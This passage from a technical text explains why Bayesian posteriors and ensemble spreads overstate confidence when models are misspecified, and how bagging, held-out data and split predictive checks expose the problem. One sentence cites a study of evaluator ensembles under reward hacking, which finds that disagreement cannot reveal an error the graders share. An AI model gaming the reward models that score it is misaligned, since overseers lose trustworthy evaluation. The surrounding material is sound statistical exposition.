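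The outcome is milder if the best-fitting versions of the models coincide. Suppose two models describe an accurate balance, one in which it reads too high by some unknown amount and one in which it reads too low. The estimated bias will be close to zero under both. If both also assume the right amount of noise, the posterior probability of the first model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One model can still receive strong support, but this does little harm because the two estimates of the bias are nearly the same.

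Adding intermediate candidates can help. Van Ommen notes that the coin problem disappears if the model class contains every value from 0.2 to 0.8, but in regressions with many inputs, filling the gaps between parameter values is not enough. The class must contain every mixture of its members to guarantee that the posterior concentrates as fast as it would for a correct model, and this is rarely practical.

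### When one model is slightly better

Exact ties are rare, so the behaviour of near-ties matters more in practice. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, extended the result to them. Let σ be the standard deviation of one observation's contribution to the log odds. After n observations the log odds have a mean of nΔ and a standard deviation of σ√n. The ratio of the two is the effect size:

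$$r = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

In a large dataset, the posterior probability of the better model is close to 1 with probability Φ(r), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below r, and close to 0 otherwise. Huggins and Miller proved this as a limit in which the models draw closer together as n grows, so that r stays fixed. They extended the result to three or more models, where it also depends on the correlations between the models' log-likelihoods.

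For two fixed models, r grows like √n, so the better one wins in the end. Yang and Zhu illustrate the delay with a fair coin and the candidates 0.42 and 0.6, for which Δ is 0.0074 and σ is 0.36. The resulting probabilities are:

| Tosses | Effect size | Better candidate (0.42) above 99% | Worse candidate (0.6) above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 14% of datasets | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 59% | 15% |
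| 10,000 | 2.0 | 97% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 6.5 | nearly all | almost none |

If one of the two candidates were true, the other would exceed 99% posterior probability in at most about 1% of datasets. Here the worse candidate exceeds 99% more often than that at sample sizes from 36 to 11,611. The risk rises at first because the random walk reaches extreme values well before the drift is large enough to determine its direction.

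The overconfidence depends on the candidates erring in different directions. The candidate 0.4 is as far from the truth as 0.6, so comparing it with 0.42 gives the same Δ. But 0.4 and 0.42 make similar predictions for every toss, which reduces σ to 0.04. The effect size after 100 tosses is therefore 1.8 instead of 0.20.

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) worked out what makes the log odds vary in linear regression. The variance is large when the models' best approximations differ widely, when each model has flexible parts that the other lacks, or when both assume too little noise. A small set of very different theories is therefore riskier to compare than a dense set of overlapping ones.

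### Evidence from evolutionary trees

In phylogenetics, each possible family tree for a set of species is a separate model, and the data are aligned DNA or protein sequences. The first Bayesian analysis gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. According to Yang and Zhu, biologists now commonly report these probabilities only when they are below 100%, because most of them are 100%.

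Overconfidence can be proved when two posteriors give high probability to incompatible answers, but not from high probabilities alone. Yang (2008), in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, reported that Bayesian analyses often give high probabilities to clearly incorrect trees. Huggins and Miller reanalysed his data, mitochondrial sequences from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They used five models of how sequences change over time and found the set of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability under each. The set from the simplest DNA model had no tree in common with three of the other sets and overlapped by 0.2% with the fourth. When they split the DNA positions into two halves and applied the simplest model to each, the two sets again had no tree in common. Two such sets can't both contain the true tree, so at least one posterior put 99% of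 its probability on wrong trees, even though nobody knows the true tree for certain.

Other comparisons also suggest that Bayesian posteriors are overconfident. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, found that posterior support for groups of species in real protein data reached 100% when about 80% of bootstrap resamples supported the group. Morrison (2010), in *Bayesian posterior probabilities*, summarises a set of simulations from 2004, where the true tree was known. The posterior probabilities were much too large when the analysis model was simpler than the process that generated the data. Morrison argues that they were slightly too large even when the two matched.

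The coin-flip theorem explains much of this. Yang and Zhu simulated sequences for four species that all split from one point, so none of the three possible pairings was right. Some DNA positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all. As the sequences grew longer, the share of datasets in which one tree's posterior probability exceeded 99% rose from 8% to 97%. They then simulated a true tree with one very short branch, so the model with that tree was only slightly less wrong than its rivals. A wrong tree exceeded 99% in 4% of datasets with 1,000 positions, 17% with 10,000, 10% with 100,000 and none with a million. The share rose and then fell, as it did with the candidates 0.42 and 0.6.

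Yang and Zhu point out that non-coding DNA gives more extreme probabilities than protein-coding genes do. That counts against the explanation, favored by some biologists, that the extreme probabilities come from dependence between DNA positions, which would make the data less informative than the models assume. If that were the cause, protein-coding genes should give the more extreme probabilities, because their positions interact more.

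But the theorem can't explain errors that always favour the same wrong tree. Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009), in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, studied the tendency to group fast-changing species together. They simulated four species with no true pairing, two of them fast-changing, and analysed the data with the correct model of sequence change. The Bayesian method paired the fast-changing species in over 70% of datasets, instead of the expected third, and more data strengthened the bias. They attributed the bias to averaging over uncertain branch lengths. In real sequences of the protein elongation factor 1, the method placed a parasite related to fungi next to distantly related microbes, with strong support. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the branch lengths instead of averaging over them, made the same mistake with a simple model but recovered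 the correct position with richer ones.

Not all tree posteriors are overconfident. Klawitter and Drummond (2026), in *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies with applications to coverage analysis*, compared two models of evolutionary rates on datasets of cephalopods, a protein family and the Indo-European languages. The two models had different most probable trees, but each tree was well inside the other model's credible set. With 80 to 161 species, proteins or languages per dataset, the posteriors were spread over a vast number of trees.

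Similar instability appears in other fields. Oelrich and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. Some version exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but five different versions did so at least once. In a brain-imaging study of which region first receives speech signals, one region had a posterior probability of 1.00, but a noticeable share of resamples conclusively supported another region.

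### Bagging the posterior

Resampling can also serve as a repair. BayesBag, which phylogeneticists first proposed in the early 2000s, averages the posterior over resampled datasets:

1. Draw k observations with replacement from the n in the dataset.
2. Compute the posterior probability of each model from this resample alone.
3. Repeat both steps about 100 times and average the probabilities for each model.

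Suppose the fair coin gives 55 heads in 100 tosses. The ordinary posterior favours the model with a heads probability of 0.8 over the model with 0.2 by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Resamples of 100 tosses contain 55 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About one in seven has more tails than heads and so favours the 0.2 model, and about one in twenty is a tie. The bagged posterior, which averages the posteriors from these resamples, gives the 0.8 model a probability of 0.84.

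Huggins and Miller proved that in large samples the bagged probability of model m₁ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{c}\; W\right), \qquad W \sim N(r, 1), \qquad c = \frac{k}{n}$$

W is the log odds from the full dataset divided by σ√n. In the example, W is 1 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Smaller resamples reduce c, which pulls the probability towards one half. The limit result holds for any prior that gives both models some weight, provided k grows faster than √n. The table shows the formula's results for a dataset of 10,000 observations.

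| Resample size | k at n = 10,000 | Limit for equally wrong models | Middle 95% of bagged probabilities for equally wrong models | Median probability of the better model at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10,000 | uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.98 |
| n^0.95 | 6,310 | one half, very slowly | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.94 |
| n^0.75 | 1,000 | one half | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

At r = 2, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about one dataset in 44. With resamples the same size as the dataset (k = n), the better model's bagged probability falls below 10% only if W is below −1.28, which happens in about one dataset in 2,000. Resamples of size n^0.75 are even safer but lose much of the evidence for the better model. Huggins and Miller recommend n^0.95 by default, and n^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and there is plenty of data.

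The main drawback is having to compute about 100 posteriors instead of one, although the computations can run in parallel. With 100 resamples, the random error of the average is at most about 0.05. If the resamples are small, it may take more of them to use all the data. With n = 10,000 observations and resamples of size k = 1,000, it takes about 122 resamples to be 95% sure that every observation appears at least once.

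Huggins and Miller tested the method on feature selection, which means choosing which inputs to include in a regression. In one simulation the outcome depended on the cube of a single input out of ten, while the models were linear and could use at most two inputs. Two pairs of inputs tied for best. In large datasets the ordinary posterior concentrated on one pair, and either pair was equally likely to be the one. Bagging with resampled datasets of size n or n^0.95 spread the weight across both pairs, and size n^0.75 gave even more stable results. On four real datasets, including California house prices, bagged probabilities generally varied less between random subsets of the data and stayed closer to the result from the full dataset.

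For the whale trees, bagging with k = n raised the overlap between the simplest DNA model and the other three DNA models from almost nothing to between 31% and 52%. With bagging, the simplest model's results for the two halves of the DNA overlapped by 21% to 32%. For the protein model, the overlap between halves was only 1.5% at most. Bagging removed many of the contradictions, but greater agreement between posteriors does not show that the trees are right.

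### Bagging for parameters

The same procedure works for a parameter if the analyst averages the posterior distributions from the resamples. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, show that the bagged variance is the sum of two parts: the average posterior variance, and the variance of the posterior mean across resamples. In the notation of the previous section, Bochkina gives the limiting covariance for k = n as

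$$\frac{1}{n}\left(H^{-1} + H^{-1} J H^{-1}\right)$$

This adds the posterior's own width to the sandwich covariance, so the interval is wider than it needs to be for θ\*. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be, and setting k = 2n corrects this.

Huggins and Miller drew six datasets of 100 observations with a standard deviation of 5 and analysed them with a model that assumed a standard deviation of 1. Five of the six ordinary 95% intervals missed the true mean, but all six bagged intervals contained it. They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the true value. Two valid 95% intervals from independent datasets must overlap at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the time. In this example, ordinary intervals overlap only 42% of the time, and bagged intervals over 99%.

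Comparing the two variances also helps to choose the resample size. Huggins and Miller fit a model that would be correct if any of the candidates were, and calculate the index 1 − 2v/v\*, where v is the ordinary variance of a parameter and v\* is the bagged variance at k = n. The index is about zero for a correct model, and they treat values above 0.3 as a sign of serious misspecification. It is 0.92 for the model with the wrong standard deviation. But a low value is weak evidence that the model is right. For the straight line fitted to a parabola, the index is 0.07 at x = 0, where the line was wrong by 7 posterior standard deviations.

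### What bagging cannot restore

Bagging adds uncertainty only where resamples give different results. Every resample from the parabola gives nearly the same wrong line, so the error at x = 0 is still about 4.6 bagged standard deviations at n = 100 and 46 at n = 10,000. Bagging is also unlikely to correct the false grouping of fast-changing species, because the resamples have the same bias as the original data.

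Bagging helped with the fair coin because the truth lay halfway between the candidates, so a more even average moved the forecast towards it. It doesn't help with the earlier coin that gave 90 heads in 100 tosses, where the candidates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A resample favours 0.75 over 0.5 whenever more than 63% of its tosses are heads, and almost all resamples meet that condition. The bagged probability of the 0.75 candidate is therefore almost 1, and the forecast stays at 0.75. Only a new candidate close to 0.9 would correct it, and Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may still be misspecified.

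## Reading the spread of an ensemble

Ensembles have the same limit as bagging, because an error shared by every member does not change the spread, as with the five temperature forecasts that were all too cold. A small spread indicates a small error only if there is reason to think the members share little of their error.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose that member k predicts

$$f_k = t + b + e_k$$

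where t is the true value, b is an error common to all members and eₖ is the member's individual error. The individual errors average zero and have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of K members then has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f - t)^2\right] = b^2 + v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging the members' predictions leaves their shared error b unchanged and reduces only the uncorrelated part of their remaining errors eₖ. The spread depends on differences between predictions, such as f₁ − f₂ = e₁ − e₂, which don't contain b. The variance among the K members, computed with K − 1 in the denominator, therefore estimates only v(1 − ρ), where v is the variance of each eₖ and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

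If b = 0.2, v = 0.01 and ρ = 0, an analyst who treats the errors of five members as independent and unbiased would give their average a standard error of √(0.01/5), or 0.045. With 100 members, the standard error falls to 0.01, but the typical error of the average only falls from 0.205 to 0.200. The truth is therefore typically about 4.5 standard errors from the average with five members and 20 with 100. The table adds two cases with v = 0.01.

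| Common error b | Correlation ρ | Members | Standard error calculated from the spread | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.205 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.090 |

The epistemic term of a deep ensemble is the variance among its members, not divided by the number of members K, so adding members doesn't shrink it. In the main example, its square root stays close to 0.1, which is only half the actual error.

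Correlation also limits how much extra members help. K members with pairwise correlation ρ reduce the individual error as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members would. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred members reduce it about as much as two independent ones.

No statistic based on the differences between members can reveal the shared error b. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also concludes that, when an ensemble scores the outputs of a system under optimisation, disagreement between its members cannot identify a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

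Labelled data let the analyst estimate how much error the ensemble members share. If the predictions of five members have a variance of 0.01 and their average has a mean squared error of 0.042 on labelled inputs, individual error accounts for 0.01/5 = 0.002 and shared error for the remaining 0.040. If the outcomes are noisy, the analyst must also subtract the variance of the noise from the 0.040, but that variance is often unknown. The estimate applies only to inputs like the labelled ones.

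### What makes errors shared

The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their random starts and the order of their training data. They have the following in common:

- They train on the same sample. If it happens to contain too many high readings in some region, every member predicts too high there.
- They learn from the same labels. If annotators consistently label huskies as wolves, every member learns the mistake, and a test set with the same labels won't reveal it.
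- They minimise the same loss. Squared error fits every member to the mean outcome, even if the user needs the median.
- They have the same architecture. Least squares has a single solution, so five lines fitted to the same points from the parabola would coincide exactly and have no spread at all.
- They have the same regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, which favours smooth functions. Every member then flattens a sharp peak in much the same way.

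Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources. Four of them correspond to terms in the formula for the squared error.

| Source | Meaning | Term in the formula | Part of a deep ensemble's spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class | b | No |
| Estimation bias | Systematic gap between that predictor and the average trained model | b | No |
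| Data uncertainty | Variation from one training dataset to another | vρ | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Variation from random starts and data order | v(1 − ρ) | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | A difference between the training and test distributions | Can change all of them | Only if members react differently |

Data uncertainty counts as correlation because all members train on the same dataset, so chance variation in that sample shifts their predictions together. Large networks have little approximation error in principle, so the estimation bias from regularisation matters most for them.

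Jiménez and colleagues tested this on a synthetic regression with one input between 0 and 1. The true curve oscillates rapidly below 0.4, where the data have almost no noise, and is simple above 0.4, where the noise is large. They trained an ensemble of ten networks, each of which predicted a mean and a noise variance. A correct split of the uncertainty would be high in epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high in aleatoric uncertainty above it.

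On the left, the networks missed the oscillations, but the epistemic estimate stayed low. The error went into the aleatoric estimate instead, as the missing curvature did for the line fitted to a parabola. A network trained by log loss with normal noise learns a variance whose expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2(x)\right] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

where f is the true curve, f̂ the fitted one and σ² the true noise variance. A user who trusted the split would conclude that more data or a better model could not help in exactly the region where they would help most.

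To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the known process and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points, the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041. The deep ensemble's epistemic variance averaged 0.007, a standard deviation of about 0.08, and its bias averaged 0.147. With 500 points, the ensemble's variance fell to 0.004 and its bias to 0.100, so the bias was still larger than the standard deviation. Training each member on a bootstrap resample should add data uncertainty to the spread, but the variance was only 0.006 with 100 points and 0.003 with 500.

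The example is deliberately simple, and longer training or a larger network might well have fit the oscillations. But Jiménez and colleagues report the same problems on a real regression dataset, which they split into 100 separate parts in place of fresh samples. They recommend reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. That seems right for deep ensembles but not for every method. At 100 points, one sampling method for Bayesian networks gave an average variance of 2.1, about fifty times the reference value, and the researchers attribute this to a failure to learn the function.

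### Ensembles of different language models

In 2026, several groups measured shared error among language models and found that much of it remains even when an ensemble combines models that different developers trained in different ways.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that grade the answers of other models. Two graders built from the same base model with different training seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model therefore reduced the correlation more than changing the seed did. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of independent graders by only 0.11.

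Correlations were higher in other tasks. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within a developer's model family and 0.53 between families. By a measure based on the correlation matrix, the 17 were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates, such as the order of magnitude of an unfamiliar quantity. Two models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after adjustments for extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

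The estimation study also compared repeated answers from one model to the same question. After the researchers subtracted the model's average error on the question in that run, the remaining errors of two answers were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Repeated sampling therefore measures the model's average answer more precisely but does not reduce the error of that average.

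When several models miss the same multiple-choice question, they usually choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes alone did not show which one.

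Correlated errors can have causes other than missing knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced most of the pattern in errors across its models to a preference for certain answer letters, and little remained after the researchers rotated the options. Within a single model, shared prompts and random seeds produced similar patterns. These causes are much easier to fix than a gap in the training data, so it makes sense to check for them first by shuffling the options and giving every sampled answer its own seed.

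### Graph networks that barely disagree

The spread can also be too small because the architecture limits how much the members can differ. A graph neural network makes predictions for the nodes of a graph, such as the traffic speed at each point on a road map. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested standard deep ensembles of these networks on eight datasets, mostly with five members.

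The clearest failure was on a Californian road network. A constant forecast, with the same mean and variance at every location, had a log loss of 1.37. A single graph network scored 2.51 and an ensemble of five scored 2.39, although both predicted speeds more accurately than the constant forecast. Their variances were far too small, and averaging the five networks barely increased them. A Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured locations, scored 0.98 on the same graph.

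On six other datasets, the ensemble beat the constant forecast but improved little on a single network. It raised the probability of the test labels by less than 1% in classification and by typically about 5%, and at most about 14%, in regression. Vieira and colleagues compare this with gains of about 20% in earlier work on images, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. On two of the three regression datasets, combining the ensemble's average prediction with the variance of one randomly chosen member gave almost the same gain, so the improvement there came from a better average and almost none of it from the spread.

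They also tested two of the datasets under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relationship to be learned stays the same. They trained the networks on nodes in loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested them on nodes in dense ones. Accuracy fell sharply, with the share of variance explained on the regression dataset dropping from 60% to 36%. The ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 1% in classification and below 3% in regression.

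This test measured likelihood and did not measure disagreement directly. But in classification, the ensemble's expected gain over its average member is zero only if all members give the true class the same probability, and the gain grows as those probabilities diverge. A gain below 1% therefore implies that the members still nearly agreed. The inference is less direct for regression.

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation. All members fit the training nodes, so they agree there. If each member's predictions also change little between neighbouring nodes, the members cannot move far apart on the nodes in between. For an exact fit, they prove that

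$$V \le \frac{R - R_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

V is the epistemic variance summed over all nodes. R is an upper limit on the expected roughness of a member's predictions, measured by the squared differences between neighbouring nodes, and R_min is the least roughness that fits the training labels. λ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Smooth predictions are enough to make V small. If the true values are rough, the members still agree, but they are all wrong in the same way because their predictions are too smooth.

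The bound ignores how training proceeds, so it is only a partial explanation. On the road network, a Bayesian version of the same type of network scored 1.32, slightly better than the constant forecast. Smoothing therefore doesn't rule out useful uncertainty estimates, but random starts alone did not produce them.

### Where disagreement ranks errors well

Disagreement within an ensemble can still be informative if the shared error cancels out of the quantity of interest. *Wrong Together*, in which 58% of the error variance was common to all simulators, shows this for language models that simulate respondents to opinion polls. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries, and the study compared the resulting percentages for each country with existing survey results.

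The study distinguishes levels from contrasts. A level is the share of people in one country who choose an answer, and a contrast is the difference in that share between two countries. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points after allowing for sampling error. The study then measured how often the simulators disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 by chance. It was 0.71 for levels and 0.87 for contrasts.

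The likely reason is that 65% of the shared error was the same in every country. If all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points everywhere, their disagreement doesn't reveal the error, but subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes it. The models differ on a larger share of the error that remains, and their disagreement can reveal that share.

The study tested this explanation by correcting the simulators' estimates with human data. For each answer option, it calculated the average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the mean error of the levels by a third, from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. As a control, the study shuffled the corrections between questions, which increased the error to 24.6 points. The real correction did not change the simulators' disagreement, which was supposed to measure the error,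 and the AUC for levels barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71.

Even for contrasts, low disagreement was not enough reason to accept an estimate unchecked, though high disagreement helped show which estimates to check first. When the study set aside the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement, as if to check them with real respondents, 54.8% of the rest were still invalid, compared with 63.7% before. These percentages exclude the roughly half of contrasts for which the data allowed no clear verdict.

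How well an ensemble's spread indicates its error depends on how much of that error the members share. For complete distributions of answers, 94% of the error variance was common to all simulators, and the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. The study reanalysed old surveys rather than predicting new ones, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

### What ensembles do improve

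The first argument for deep ensembles is their accuracy. In the original experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained up to ten networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast probabilities, fell from 0.317 × 10⁻³ to 0.280 × 10⁻³ and 0.275 × 10⁻³.

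These figures closely fit the formula for shared and individual error. Going from one member to K reduces the expected squared error by v(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/K), so five members should achieve 89% (0.8/0.9) of the improvement from ten. The observed share is 88%. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of members gives a Brier score of about 0.270, which is about 85% of a single network's score. This consists of shared error and randomness in the labels, which no ensemble of this kind can remove.

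They also showed images of letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits. The ensemble's forecasts became less certain as the number of members grew. A rival method, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, stayed highly confident about some letters. But the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. An unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one can mislead every member in the same way.

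Later work questioned whether the spread was responsible for these benefits. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with one larger network that had about the same Brier score. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small classifier. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so the ensemble and the larger network mostly helped with the same images.

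This makes sense because, under squared error, the spread has an exact meaning at every input:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - t)^2 - (\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The left-hand side is how much better the average is than a typical member, and the right-hand side is the spread. The identity holds whatever the truth is. A large spread means that averaging has helped a lot, but it doesn't measure how much error is left.

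Abe and colleagues also tested the belief that members disagree more on unfamiliar data because the training data no longer constrain them. Disagreement rose on such data, but so did each network's own uncertainty. Among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar data. Ensembles also lost as much accuracy on unfamiliar data as single networks that were equally accurate on familiar data, even when the ensemble members had different architectures. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve a network, since training one large model to match them isn't always easy, but they object to treating the spread as evidence that a single model could not supply.

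More recent results in engineering are fairly favourable. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compared deep ensembles with two other methods on a large set of car-aerodynamics simulations. All three generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. After the researchers rescaled the uncertainty with validation data, the intervals contained the true values about as often as stated for new cases from the same distribution. But the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the purpose, so a method's good performance in one application is weak evidence that it will perform well in another.

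### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

A more ambitious use of ensembles is to estimate the error rate on unlabeled data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two networks trained separately on the same data disagree about as often as either of them is wrong. If this held on new data, a classifier's error could be measured by training it twice and counting the disagreements.

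Their proof assumes that the ensemble's votes are calibrated. Each member votes for one class, and the share of votes for a class serves as its probability. Across all inputs and classes, a class that receives a share q of the votes must be correct in a share q of cases. Suppose 70% of the members vote for cat and 30% for dog on each image in a group. Two randomly chosen members disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the votes are calibrated, 70% of the images are cats and 30% are dogs. A random member is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

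The condition fails when members make the same errors. If 95% of the members vote for cat on each of a set of images, but only 60% of those images are cats, two random members disagree with probability 0.095, while a random member is wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a particular measure of calibration error, but that measure is large in these cases.

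Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking the calibration condition on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can count the errors directly. Without labels, a user has to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. They tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, using its test images and a second collection with the same classes but partly different sources. On both test sets, calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on the second. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the networks disagree most or the data are unfamiliar, which is when a user most needs it.

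They did confirm part of the original observation, that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, with an offset. The calibration theory does not explain this relationship. Disagreement may therefore show which groups of inputs have higher error rates, even where it is a poor estimate of the rates themselves. The choice of ensemble members also matters. In a small follow-up analysis, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* found that the answers of two larger models flagged one language model's mistakes better than 100 repeated answers from the model itself.

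## Testing the model on data from the training distribution

An error that all ensemble members share doesn't change their spread, but it appears when an analyst compares their predictions with outcomes that weren't used to fit any of them. Each such test detects some wrong models and misses others, so one test is rarely enough.

### Residuals and calibration

The simplest test uses labelled data that the analyst set aside before fitting, and examines the residuals, which are each outcome minus its forecast mean. If the model is right, the residuals scatter around zero at every input, and any pattern counts as a failure. For the straight line fitted to a parabola, the residuals are mostly positive at both ends of the interval and mostly negative in the middle. Out of 100 held-out points, about ten have inputs below 0.1. Their residuals average 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.03, so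 a plot of the residuals against x should reveal the curvature.

A calibration check compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. For example, 95% forecast intervals should contain 95% of the held-out outcomes. The line passes this test over the full range of inputs, but for inputs below 0.1 its intervals contain only 89% of outcomes. Ten points in that region would give about one miss on average instead of half a miss, a difference too small to be evidence of miscalibration. Detecting a bias in the residuals usually takes far fewer points than detecting the resulting loss of coverage.

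A model can pass both tests and still lack part of the mechanism. For example, the residuals of the temperature models without a wind input may show no pattern against the inputs the models do have. Residuals are therefore also worth plotting against time, place and any other variable the model leaves out.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real dataset with datasets simulated from the fitted model:

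1. Choose a statistic, which is a number that summarises a dataset, such as its mean or its largest value.
2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior and simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times and find the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

This share is the p-value, and the model fails the check if the p-value is close to 0 or 1. The result depends heavily on which statistic is checked. The line fitted to a parabola reproduces the mean and variance of the outcomes, so it passes a check on either, but it fails a check on the average outcome for inputs below 0.1.

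The check is also easy to pass because it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which a normal model with unknown mean and fixed variance is fitted to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean does not converge as the sample grows. The test statistic is the sample mean. The posterior also centres on the sample mean, so about half of the simulated means lie above it, and the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Two earlier proposals rescale the p-value so that it is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is correct. In this example, the rescaled p-value is evenly distributed for Cauchy data too, so the check still can't detect the problem.

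Moran and colleagues instead fit the model to one part of the data and compute the statistic on the other part. Under the normal model, the means of two parts with n observations each should differ by about σ√(2/n), but when the data are Cauchy, the difference does not shrink as n grows. With σ = 1 and a 5% rejection level, the held-out check rejects the normal model in 91% of datasets when each part has 100 observations, and in 99% when each has 10,000. An ordinary check on the largest value would also have detected the misfit, so using the data twice does the most harm when the statistic closely follows a fitted parameter.

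Holding data out also exposes overfitting. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 inputs, a wide prior on the coefficients let the model fit the noise. As the prior widened, the held-out p-value fell towards zero, while the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5. The same contrast appeared in a topic model of *New York Times* articles.

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, worked out which wrong models still pass the held-out version. A model that can't match the average value of the statistic will fail once the dataset is large enough. If it can match the average, more data may not help. For a normal model with the wrong fixed standard deviation, and the mean as the statistic, the share of large datasets that fail at the 5% level is

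$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{\rho}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{true standard deviation}}{\text{assumed standard deviation}}$$

The test rejects the model 84% of the time at ρ = 10, 33% at ρ = 2 and 0.01% at ρ = 0.5, whatever the sample size. A model that assumes too much noise, as at ρ = 0.5, therefore almost always passes.

Li and Huggins's remedy is to divide the data into many parts, run the held-out check on each, and test whether the p-values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. If the model assumes too much noise, the p-values cluster around 0.5. They recommend slightly fewer than √n parts, so 5,000 observations give about 64 parts of 78. They tried this with a Poisson model on counts that varied much more than a Poisson distribution allows. With the mean as the statistic, the ordinary check almost never rejected the model, the single held-out check rejected it about 90% of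 the time, and the divided check's rejection rate approached 100%. The choice of check mattered little when the statistic was the average square, because all three rejection rates then approached 100%.

How to split the data depends on the model's purpose. For time series, Li and Huggins suggest holding out the last part of the series if the model will make long-range forecasts, and short stretches throughout the series if it will make short-range ones. If the data are grouped, holding out whole groups tests the model's assumptions about how groups differ.

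### Simulation-based calibration

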